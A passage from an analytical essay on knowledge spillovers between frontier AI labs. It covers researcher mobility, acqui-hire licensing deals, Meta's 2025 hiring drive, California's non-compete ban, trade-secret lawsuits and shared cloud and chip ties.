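The equation assumes that copying starts as soon as the leader advances. Epoch AI points out that even if a rival understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it would still need to train its own model, which might take three months. If a follower can learn only what the leader knew T months ago, its steady gap becomes T + d/k. This delay is a third possible explanation of the observed lags. If both followers have a shortfall of 0.2 and a copying rate of 10%, but the domestic one learns of advances immediately and the foreign one five months late, the gaps are again two months and seven. That could happen if ideas spread around San Francisco through new hires and conversations while the leader is still training its model, but reach Hangzhou only after the release. After a breakthrough, both followers would recover at the same speed, but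 the foreign one would start five months later.

The equation ignores the delay between building a model and releasing it, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in its model of AI competition. That paper also cites older work on research races in which firms respond to their rivals, so a laggard may try to leap ahead or give up. The equation can't represent either response because it keeps d fixed.

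Leading labs also copy from the labs behind them by reading their papers and studying their open-weight models. Epoch AI doubts that copying favors labs with little compute enough to offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. It also suggests that knowledge spreading within a region probably gives an extra advantage to the compute-rich labs of the San Francisco Bay Area. In that case, the labs that copy fastest also have the smallest shortfall, and cases A and B are both partly true. Both d and k may also change over time, particularly if AI systems take over the research.

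The most consequential assumption may be that a follower always copies more when it is further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the Nelson–Phelps equation with a "logistic" version in which distant followers find the leader's technology harder to use. This limits how much copying can add per month, however wide the gap. If a lab's shortfall is 0.7 and copying can never add more than 0.5, the gap never settles and eventually widens by about a fifth of a month every month. The logistic version fit data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better. It implied that 27 countries with very little schooling would fall further behind the United States in productivity, and 22 of them did. Chinese AI labs have well-educated staff, but a lab that cannot afford to run the experiments behind a new method may be in a similar position.

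## Researchers who move between companies

Copying may be faster inside the United States because researchers there often change employers without changing cities. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers have kept moving among the leading American labs since. Each knows a good deal about what their last employer tried and how it turned out.

### What a researcher can take along

California law generally allows a researcher who trains large models to leave one lab and start at a rival a week later. The researcher's most valuable knowledge is probably which ideas work at scale. Many methods that improve a small model do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of expensive chips. If a lab has ten candidate methods and only one works, it needs five or six large tests on average to find it. If a recruit remembers which one works, the lab needs only one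 test, mostly to confirm it.

Knowledge of failures helps too. A recruit who can rule out only three of the ten methods cuts the average number of tests from 5.5 to four. Outsiders have few other ways to learn which methods failed, because researchers publish successes far more often than failures.

Researchers also learn from experience how to keep a large training run going. Chips fail, the error rate suddenly jumps, or the model gets worse at something nobody is measuring. Someone who has seen the same symptom before may know that it usually comes from a bad batch of data, and so avoid wasting a month redesigning the network. This knowledge is especially tacit, since people may not recall it until the symptom appears.

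The recruit also knows which former colleagues to hire next. A paper with a hundred authors doesn't show which five did the essential work, but someone who worked with them knows, and may persuade them to follow.

Researchers who change companies leave code, training data and model weights behind, and taking copies would usually be theft of trade secrets. An unpublished recipe can also be a trade secret, even if it exists only in someone's head, so a careful recruit can't use everything they remember. The new lab has to write its own software, gather its own data and pay for its own training run. Much of the old code would be little use there anyway, because engineers wrote it around the previous lab's chips and internal tools.

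A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date, since someone who left in January knows only the methods in use by then. But those include the methods behind models that will come out in the spring, so a recruit can bring news of an advance before its release. In the gap equation, hiring can therefore shorten the delay before copying starts as well as raise the copying rate.

### How many people move, and where they go

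Founders are the easiest movers to trace. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab with a team of about 60. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 20 of them came from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI in 2024 and London-based Ineffable Intelligence in 2026. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

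For ordinary employees, the usual evidence is LinkedIn. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that 80% of Anthropic's new hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's rate means that about 18% of new hires leave each year, if they leave at a steady rate. But these figures cover all employees, including recruiters and lawyers, and Meta's covers the whole company because its AI division had no LinkedIn page of its own. A later SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), left the newer AI labs out of its retention rankings because they had too little history.

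SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. These ratios are often cited as a measure of Anthropic's appeal, but they also depend on the relative sizes of the labs. If one lab has 2,000 engineers and another has 500, and each loses 1% of them to the other every year, 20 people move one way and five the other, a ratio of 4:1 between two equally attractive employers. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, which matters most for the spread of knowledge.

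Zeki Data, a British data company, analysed 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, using public information from August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Three American rivals therefore took 60% of the leavers, though some of these people may still work in London. For the national view, this 60% is probably the most useful number in the movement data, because it shows where people with recent knowledge of a frontier lab took that knowledge.

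Zeki's ratios of arrivals to departures are harder to interpret. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Much of this variation comes from differences in growth. If two labs of 100 people each lose five, they lose the same amount of knowledge. But if one doubles in size, it has to hire 105 people, for a ratio of 21, while if the other grows by ten, it hires 15, for a ratio of 3.

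Zeki also found that DeepMind had a net loss, measured by share, in large language models and multimodal systems, which were the specialty of 19.2% of its leavers and 15.6% of its joiners. At two joiners per leaver, DeepMind would still have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Gemini, Google's main language-model project, announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Google's shares then fell more than 5% in a day (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*). Shazeer probably took more knowledge that a rival lab could use in its next model, because he had been helping to run Gemini while Jumper was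 working on proteins.

Some researchers also return to companies they had left. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI, where all three had worked before. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, report that a fourth colleague was heading there too. Zoph returned to a job in enterprise sales, so OpenAI may not have been after research secrets. He left again by June and, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, joined Google DeepMind as a vice president of research in August. He had started his career with six years at Google Brain.

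Counts based on news stories miss most of this. Keenable, which compiles such lists automatically, found 50 public moves between frontier labs in *frontier lab talent flows* and 42 in *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025*, which answered nearly the same question. Both numbers are tiny next to Zeki's 20,900 people. The second list has only one move to Meta after 2025, which is probably too few. Meta took about a fifth of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, and it seems unlikely that nearly all of them moved in the last few months of 2025. Even important researchers can move unnoticed. When Denny Zhou, who founded Google Brain's reasoning team, went to Meta in early 2026, the only public sign was a new job title on LinkedIn, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind has lost six researchers to Meta, OpenAI, and Anthropic* (2026).

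### Hiring a team through a license

A company that wants a whole team can license a startup's technology and hire its founders and selected staff at the same time. The startup continues, usually with smaller ambitions. Its investors get paid, so they have less reason to object, and the buyer may avoid the antitrust review that a full acquisition would bring.

The best-known case is Character.AI, the chatbot company that Shazeer co-founded after leaving Google. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.7 billion and hired Shazeer, his co-founder and part of the team. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection AI that March, hiring most of its roughly 70 employees and reportedly paying about $650 million. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hire its chief executive and some of its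 researchers.

These deals transfer more than ordinary hiring can, because the license lets the buyer use code and models that a lone recruit would have to leave behind, and colleagues who already know how to work together arrive as a group. But the researchers can leave again. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI about two years after the deal, taking whatever he had learned at Google with him, and OpenAI owed Google nothing for it. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes the 2024 payment as the price of hiring Shazeer and part of his team. If so, Google paid for a rather short head start.

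### Meta's hiring drive

Meta's case is the closest thing to an experiment. In April 2025 it had money, chips and offices in Silicon Valley, yet Llama 4 was far behind the leading models. Meta then tried to recruit researchers from other labs on a scale nobody had tried before.

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg made many of the offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Keenable's first list has 14 people who moved from OpenAI to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new lab's chief scientist. Meta also recruited Daniel Gross, a co-founder of SSI, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Some offers were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars,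 and a few were reportedly worth more than a billion.

Meta's offers forced its rivals to respond. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes OpenAI offering retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and letting new employees take ownership of their stock sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers, saying that this would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. The bidding made it much more expensive to copy a rival's research by hiring its staff, but the money went to the researchers. OpenAI got nothing for the research that had made its staff worth poaching, so the transfer of knowledge was still a spillover.

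The first result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, nine months after the hiring peaked. By Epoch AI's May estimates, the release cut Meta's gap to the ECI leader from 25 points to three. Meta's lag, counted from the first model to beat each score, fell from almost seven months to about two. At launch, Tech Jacks Solutions reported a slightly lower score of 154, four points behind the leader. On either estimate, Meta's progress looks more like the sudden catching up in the step-by-step models than a gradual narrowing of the gap.

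Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed the model fourth overall, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called it competitive but not dominant. The model scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, against 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it beat every rival on a difficult health benchmark.

Artificial Analysis tested Meta's later models in *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The October figures below come from Chen (2026), *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. Artificial Analysis changed its index several times during these months, so scores in different rows are not comparable, and the gaps are only roughly comparable.

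| Month (2026) | Meta's model | Score | Best score from any company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| Late October, new index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 14 |

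The last row shows scores after Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in late October. 60% of the new index relied on private tests or hidden answers, which developers can't easily train for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top six places. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, below the 46 of a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the drop is because Muse Wonder is weaker than Muse Wonder Full, and the new index also covers different subjects. Still, Meta may have been farther from the frontier in the fall than its earlier scores implied.

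Even with that correction, Meta recovered quickly from Llama 4. It's hard to tell how much the new people contributed, because Meta changed nearly everything at once. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a fourteen-month overhaul in which the company rebuilt its software from first principles. Meta also trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power, and having more and better chips would have helped any team.

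Thinking Machines is a useful comparison because it had experienced people but lacked a frontier lab's other resources. Its founders had held senior jobs at OpenAI, and it raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By January 2026 it had released some research papers and one product, a tool for adapting other developers' open models. Kahn and Goldman suggest that such startups lose staff partly because of lower cash pay, difficulty getting enough chips and a lack of products. SSI, which raised $1 billion in 2024, had not released a model by January 2026 either, though Sutskever had said it might not release anything before a fundamental breakthrough.

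Thinking Machines had launched publicly less than a year earlier, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on this evidence. But Meta's recruits needed only nine months to produce a model near the frontier, and the obvious difference is that they joined a company that already had data centers, thousands of engineers and steady cash. Anthropic shows that experienced people can build all of this themselves, though it took them about three years to get from the company's founding in 2021 to first place in March 2024.

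OpenAI retook first place in August 2025, just after Meta's recruitment of its researchers peaked, and held it for most of the following year. That fits the idea that departing researchers spread what they knew without OpenAI losing that knowledge, though a lab with OpenAI's staff could perhaps have absorbed a real loss of talent too. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek also got close to the frontier without hiring from this pool of researchers, which limits how much of any lab's progress job moves can explain.

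### Did the recruits bring knowledge, or just talent?

A more basic problem with all the movement data is that good researchers like to join labs that are already doing well. Google's best models had dropped out of the top five on various rankings before Shazeer and Jumper left, so their departures can't have caused the drop. SignalFire suggests that engineers went to Anthropic partly because they liked using Claude. If strong labs attract strong people, hiring and success will be correlated even when recruits bring no knowledge from their old employers.

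Researchers who study other industries have the same difficulty, and they have used patents to address it. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations show roughly who used whose ideas. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) used these citations to study the semiconductor industry and found that engineers' moves between firms influenced how knowledge spread within a region. This is close to the evidence the national view needs. But a firm may hire an engineer because it already uses that engineer's work, in which case it would have cited the work without the hire.

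*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) compared the same firm before and after a hire. It counted how often the firm cited patents the recruit had filed at earlier jobs, and how often it cited similar patents whose inventors it hadn't hired. If the firm was just becoming more interested in the field, citations to both sets should have risen together. Relative to the comparison set, citations to the recruits' patents rose by about 219%, to roughly three times what they would otherwise have been. A firm's sudden interest in one narrow specialty could still explain some of this increase, but the study is about as good evidence as patent data allow that hiring brings in ideas as well as clever people.

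Almost half of the increase, however, came from recruits building on their own old inventions. Their share stayed high for years rather than falling as colleagues picked up the ideas. Much of the knowledge seems to stay with the person. If AI is similar, a lab that hires a star can use what the star knows for as long as the star stays, and a lab with high turnover may learn less from its recruits than the number of arrivals suggests.

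Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, studied how Wall Street stock analysts, whom investors rank every year, performed after changing firms. Star analysts' performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was steepest for those who joined weaker firms or moved alone. Those who brought teammates or joined a stronger firm had no significant decline. Analysts depend on an employer's clients and sales staff in ways AI researchers don't, but researchers depend at least as much on an employer's computing cluster, which may be part of why Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went back to OpenAI together.

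## California's ban on non-compete agreements and the limits of trade-secret law

Researchers can move quickly between San Francisco's labs because California courts won't enforce a non-compete agreement, a contract that bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time. In most other American states, an employer can enforce one if its terms are reasonable. If employees who change jobs carry most of the knowledge that moves between American labs, this old state law could be one reason company leads are so short.

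### What section 16600 voids

The rule dates from 1872 and has been section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code since 1941. It voids any contract to the extent that it keeps someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected some employers' argument that narrow restrictions should survive. The case concerned a tax manager whose contract kept him from serving many of his old clients for 18 months.

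*California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (Vaquill AI, 2026) lists a few exceptions to the ban. Someone who sells a business, or their entire stake in one, can agree not to compete with the buyer. Similar exceptions cover partners and members of limited liability companies when they leave or the firm dissolves. All of these exceptions apply to owners, so a company that buys an AI startup can bind its founders for a while but not an engineer who owns none of it. License-and-hire deals like Google's with Character.AI are not obviously sales of a business, so the sale exception may not cover even the founders.

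Two amendments passed by the California Legislature took effect in January 2024. Under *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), void non-compete clauses are unenforceable no matter where or when the parties signed them, and employers may not try to enforce them. Workers can sue for damages or an injunction and recover their legal fees if they win. *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023) wrote the *Edwards* decision into the code and made it unlawful even to put such a clause in a contract. Employers had until February 14, 2024 to notify current staff, and anyone they had employed since the start of 2022, individually in writing that their clauses were void.

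The clauses were void before these changes, but legislators had found that California employers kept asking staff to sign them. An engineer who doesn't know that a clause is void, or who can't afford to go to court over it, may well obey it.

Courts have also struck down some clauses that have a similar effect to a non-compete. In 2018, a California appeals court voided a clause that stopped recruiters of traveling nurses from soliciting their former colleagues. In 2020, another appeals court decided that a securities firm's confidentiality terms were so broad that they amounted to a non-compete. An AI lab that defined everything a researcher had learned there as confidential would risk the same result.

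California's ban does not always protect workers who move there from other states. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order enforcing a non-compete against a former employee of DraftKings, a Massachusetts betting company, who had taken a similar job with a rival's California subsidiary. His contract specified Massachusetts law, and the court applied it. A San Francisco lab that recruits in Boston could therefore face a dispute that it would not face when recruiting locally.

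### Where non-competes still bind

North Dakota, Oklahoma and Minnesota also have broad bans, but most states enforce a non-compete if a judge finds it reasonable in length, area and scope. Writing around 2011, the legal scholar Hyde reported that many lawyers considered non-compete disputes the least predictable kind of litigation. The clauses are common in technical work. By 2014, 35% of American workers in computing and mathematical occupations had signed one, according to a survey cited in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023).

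The Federal Trade Commission issued a national ban on non-compete agreements in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. The rule was removed from federal regulations on February 12, 2026, according to Vaquill AI, so states still decide whether to allow non-competes.

British courts enforce non-competes that are no broader than necessary to protect an employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used them in London to keep some engineers from joining competitors for about six months and senior researchers for up to a year, and that it paid them during that time. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023. The next government consulted from November 2025 to February 2026 on options ranging from a limit to a complete ban, and the law had not changed when that consultation closed.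 China allows non-competes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know a company's secrets, if the employer pays them during the restriction.

A wait of this kind is long by the standards of AI. Suppose a researcher leaves knowing the methods behind a model that will be released in three months. In California, the new employer learns about them three months before the release. With a six-month wait, it learns about them three months after the release, when it may already have worked out much of this from the product itself. After a year, the researcher's skill is still valuable, but most of their inside information is out of date.

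### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The argument that California's law helps its technology companies began with a comparison to Boston. In the 1970s Silicon Valley and the Boston area both had thriving electronics industries. Boston's lay along the Route 128 highway and included the computer makers Digital and Wang. By the early 1990s Silicon Valley was well ahead.

In a 1994 book, AnnaLee Saxenian explained the difference mainly by how people and firms dealt with one another. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often and talked to friends at competing firms. Firms there shared technology and relied on outside suppliers. Engineers on Route 128 tended to build long careers inside one large company. Hyde points out that Saxenian did not discuss the law.

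Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, added a legal explanation to the cultural one. Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California did not, so a Californian engineer with a good idea could take it to a competitor or a startup. Each employer lost some of the knowledge it had paid to develop, but gained from what its neighbors had developed. The two explanations are compatible, since a habit of changing jobs is easier to form where nobody can sue you for it. But if Gilson is right, another state could get some of the benefit by changing its law, which is much easier than importing a culture. Gilson warned, though, that other regions might not be able to repeat California's success just by copying its rules. An industry in which firms won't invest without strong protection could even lose from the change.

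There are good reasons to doubt that the law explains Silicon Valley's lead over Boston. California's rule was less clear while Silicon Valley was pulling ahead than it is now, because until 2008 some federal courts thought it allowed narrow restrictions. Companies there could also discourage employees from leaving by suing over trade secrets or paying them partly in stock they would forfeit. Engineers around Boston still changed jobs and started companies in the 1970s and 1980s. Boston's firms had also specialized in minicomputers, cabinet-sized machines that the personal computer was about to replace. And Boston recovered, particularly in biotechnology, without adopting California's rule.

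Comparing two regions can't settle this, because they differed in too many ways at once. Germany's government tried and failed to create a startup culture by making venture capital easier to raise, and Hyde attributes the failure partly to a rigid labor market in which German scientists rarely changed employers in mid-career. That case is suggestive, but Germany also has many peculiarities that could have contributed.

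### Tests of the law's effect

Later researchers tried to separate the law's effect from that of everything else about California. Hyde reports that a man in the state's computer industry was 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. This shows that workers in the industry change jobs often, but not that the law is the reason, since the law covers the average Californian too.

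In a 2006 paper, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly government survey to track job changes among college-educated men in the computer industry. The men changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that something about the state mattered, not only Silicon Valley's culture. Outside computing, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. A ban on non-competes evidently doesn't make people change jobs by itself. It may matter mostly where rivals are eager to hire one another's staff, as AI companies are.

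In 1985 Michigan's legislature created something close to an experiment when it repealed an old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident while rewriting other laws. Because the change seems to have been unplanned, Michigan's economy is unlikely to have caused it. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to follow inventors as they moved between employers, and compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce non-competes. Inventors' mobility fell by 8.1%, and by more among those with the most valuable skills. Hyde says the results hardly changed when the researchers left out the car industry. Patent records show a move only if the inventor files patents at both employers, so the study wrongly counts anyone who moved and stopped patenting as having stayed.

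Marx also interviewed about 60 inventors in speech recognition, a field close to today's AI. In Hyde's summary, a significant number could not use their skills after leaving an employer that enforced a non-compete, and they changed fields or waited out the restriction. Those who went to a competitor anyway tended to choose large companies that could afford a lawsuit. If this happened in AI, non-competes would favor Google and Meta as employers over a startup such as Anthropic in its early days.

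### Effects on innovation

Job changes matter to the national view only if they spread knowledge. In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) studied how patents changed when states made non-competes easier or harder to enforce. Stricter enforcement reduced innovation, and the reduction was larger for the most novel patents. A decline in startups could not fully explain the reduction, and Reinmuth and Rockall concluded that the likely cause was a reduced flow of knowledge between firms.

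Johnson and colleagues found a similar result using a different record of legal changes, which covered every state from 1991 to 2014. Most of the changes came from precedent-setting court decisions, so it is less likely that states changed their rules in response to how their technology industries were doing. The researchers compared patenting before and after each state's first change with patenting elsewhere over the same years. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, so that trivial ones counted for little. An average-sized move toward stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16–18%, an effect that grew over time and lasted at least ten years.

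Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a company that worries less about leaks might keep more inventions secret. To check this, Johnson and colleagues looked at drugs and medical devices, which companies nearly always patent because competitors can take the products apart. Patents in these fields also fell. They also found no sign that firms relied more on trade secrets after non-compete enforcement became stricter.

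Their evidence on how the effect works is more relevant to AI. Inventors changed jobs less under stricter enforcement, and patenting fell most in the technologies where mobility fell most. The effect was twice as large for patents that cited another American firm's work as for patents that cited only the company's own work, universities, governments or foreigners. One would expect this if recruits carry knowledge between firms.

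A serious theoretical argument for non-competes is that a company may spend less on research and training if its staff can take the results to a rival. Johnson and colleagues cite Barnett and Sichelman, two legal scholars who made this case in 2020 and criticized the methods of earlier studies. Those studies often relied on one or two legal changes or a few industries, and they had trouble showing that the law had reduced mobility and that lower mobility had then reduced innovation. Johnson and colleagues address much of this criticism by studying more legal changes and testing mobility and knowledge flows separately. Their results partly support the argument for non-competes, because firms spent more on research and other intangible investment when enforcement became stricter. But those firms still produced fewer patents, so the loss of shared knowledge seems to have outweighed the extra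 spending.

That trade-off could be different in AI. A frontier lab spends billions of dollars on research and computing power, far more per employee than the typical firm in these studies, so it has more to lose when someone leaves. But the leading labs have kept raising their spending in California, where they can't use non-competes to keep employees from joining rivals, so weak protection has evidently not discouraged them much so far.

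### What trade-secret law still forbids

Section 16600 lets people change jobs but not take their old employer's files with them. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses its secrets by improper means, if it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Courts in some states go further and accept "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone whose new job closely resembles the old one can't help using what they know. A judge may then block the move before any secret has leaked. Gilson warned in 1999 that this theory could undo the benefits of California's rule. A California appeals court rejected the theory in 2002, reasoning that it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete.

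Elon Musk's xAI tested these limits after eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI accused one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to a personal device. It sued Li and won a temporary order that kept him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential material had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew Li's job offer.

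xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of encouraging the thefts. It noted that several of the people who left had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company replied that xAI had not even alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin agreed in February 2026 and wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. The law firm behind Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes an irony in the ruling. By keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI had made it harder to argue that OpenAI used anything he took.

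xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed it again on June 15, 2026, this time without permission to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives the reason that matters most here, which is that asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. Such conversations are probably how a great deal of knowledge passes between labs. The ruling doesn't make it lawful to use a genuine secret that comes up in one. It does mean that a lab can't win a case against a rival merely by showing that the rival hired its people and asked what they used to do.

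Even a lab with better evidence might struggle to prove that a competitor used its secrets. A training method leaves few visible traces in a finished model, whereas someone who steals a customer list will eventually call the customers. Beck Reed Riden suggests that courts may look at speed instead. In a 2019 case, a judge found it suspicious that a startup demonstrated advanced self-driving features ten weeks after a competitor's former executive had left to found it. An expert testified that the startup could not have developed them independently in that time. This reasoning would be hard to apply to frontier labs, which sometimes match each other even faster with models they must have begun long before.

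Lawsuits can still harm the people involved. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving-car affiliate, sued Uber over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had allegedly taken before founding a startup that Uber bought. The judge barred Levandowski from working on the disputed technology, Uber fired him, and the companies settled for about $245 million. A researcher who knows of that case has a strong reason to take no files when leaving, only what they remember.

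Trade-secret suits may become more common. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that companies competing for AI engineers increasingly turn to them. The largest current dispute concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, and the following month it accused at least 11 more people of keeping or using its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI countersued on November 27. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Apple uses its employment practices to "trap" people who want to leave. Apple denies this and says that OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. If the case goes well for Apple, other companies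 will have more reason to use trade-secret suits as a partial substitute for the non-competes that California bans.

### What a state law can explain about a national lead

California law governs most of the job changes that matter, so the apparent national lead may be partly Californian. Johnson and colleagues also found that non-compete laws have effects beyond the states that adopt them. An average-sized tightening of enforcement in one state reduced its patenting in a typical technology by about 18%, but the same tightening in every state would have reduced patenting by 23%. Strict states were therefore not just sending their inventors elsewhere. On this evidence, a permissive rule in California benefits the country as a whole, rather than only helping California at the expense of states like Massachusetts.

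By a rough estimate from the earlier gap equation, the law could explain only part of the difference between domestic and foreign lags. In case A, where knowledge spreads faster at home, the domestic follower settles two months behind and the foreign one seven. If job changes were the only way to copy, and enforcing non-competes reduced copying by 8.1%, as it reduced mobility in Michigan, the domestic gap would grow from 2.0 to about 2.2 months. Even if the law were responsible for all of the 56% difference that Hyde reports, which is surely too generous, the domestic gap without it would be about 3.1 months, still less than half of the foreign one.

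A strict non-compete could matter much more, because it would delay moves as well as reduce their number. If every recruit had to wait six months and labs had no other way to learn from each other, the domestic gap would be eight months, longer than the foreign one. That figure is probably too high, because labs also learn from papers, products and conversations, and a six-month wait for everyone is far stricter than what most American states would produce. The estimates range from 0.2 to six extra months, depending mostly on how strictly employers would use non-competes if they could, which can't be inferred for AI from the Michigan study.

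The history of AI leads offers some evidence that the ban does not have a large effect on how long they last. California's rule was essentially the same in both 2023, when OpenAI stayed ahead of its American rivals for almost a year, and 2025, when they caught up in about three months, so it can't explain why leads got shorter. The amendments of January 2024 probably don't explain why Anthropic took first place that March, since Anthropic had been working on its model well before the amendments and non-compete clauses were already void.

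Google's three completed spells in first place were the shortest of any company's. If the reported London restrictions protect its secrets, its leads should last longer than its rivals' do. This is weak evidence, because many of Google's AI researchers work in California, and a new model can end a lead even if its makers learned nothing from the old one. But it does suggest that restricting some of the staff for a few months is not enough to keep a lead.

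The law also doesn't explain why knowledge would stop at the national border. Section 16600 protects anyone who takes a job in California, whatever the employer's nationality. As far as non-competes are concerned, a Chinese or French company could open an office in Palo Alto and hire from OpenAI as freely as Anthropic does, while a company in Boston may have trouble hiring from its own neighbors. If few people with recent frontier experience end up at foreign labs, there must be other reasons, such as visas, export controls, pay or where researchers want to live.

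## Shared investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers

Contracts and shareholdings also connect the American labs, so knowledge could pass between them even if nobody changed jobs. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceXAI, which make competing frontier models, and from Microsoft and Amazon, which have both invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and makes chips that nearly every frontier lab uses.

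Sharing investors, cloud providers or chip suppliers can affect labs in three ways that people often conflate. Information can pass through a shared partner, as when a cloud provider learns something from one lab that later helps another. A company that makes money from two labs also has less reason to shut either of them out. Finally, the ties can give labs equal access to the same inputs, especially chips. Only the passing of information is a knowledge spillover. If two labs each rent a million identical chips, they may end up equally capable without having learned anything from each other.

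In the gap equation, information raises the copying rate or shortens the delay before copying starts, while equal inputs and a supplier's willingness to serve everyone reduce the follower's shortfall. A shared supplier could therefore support either explanation of the American lead, depending on whether it helps through information or through access to inputs.

### The current ties

Until late 2025, the big cloud companies and the labs they backed mostly formed separate groups. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic from 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, and Amazon promised to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion up front and the rest if OpenAI meets certain conditions. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their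 agreement. OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

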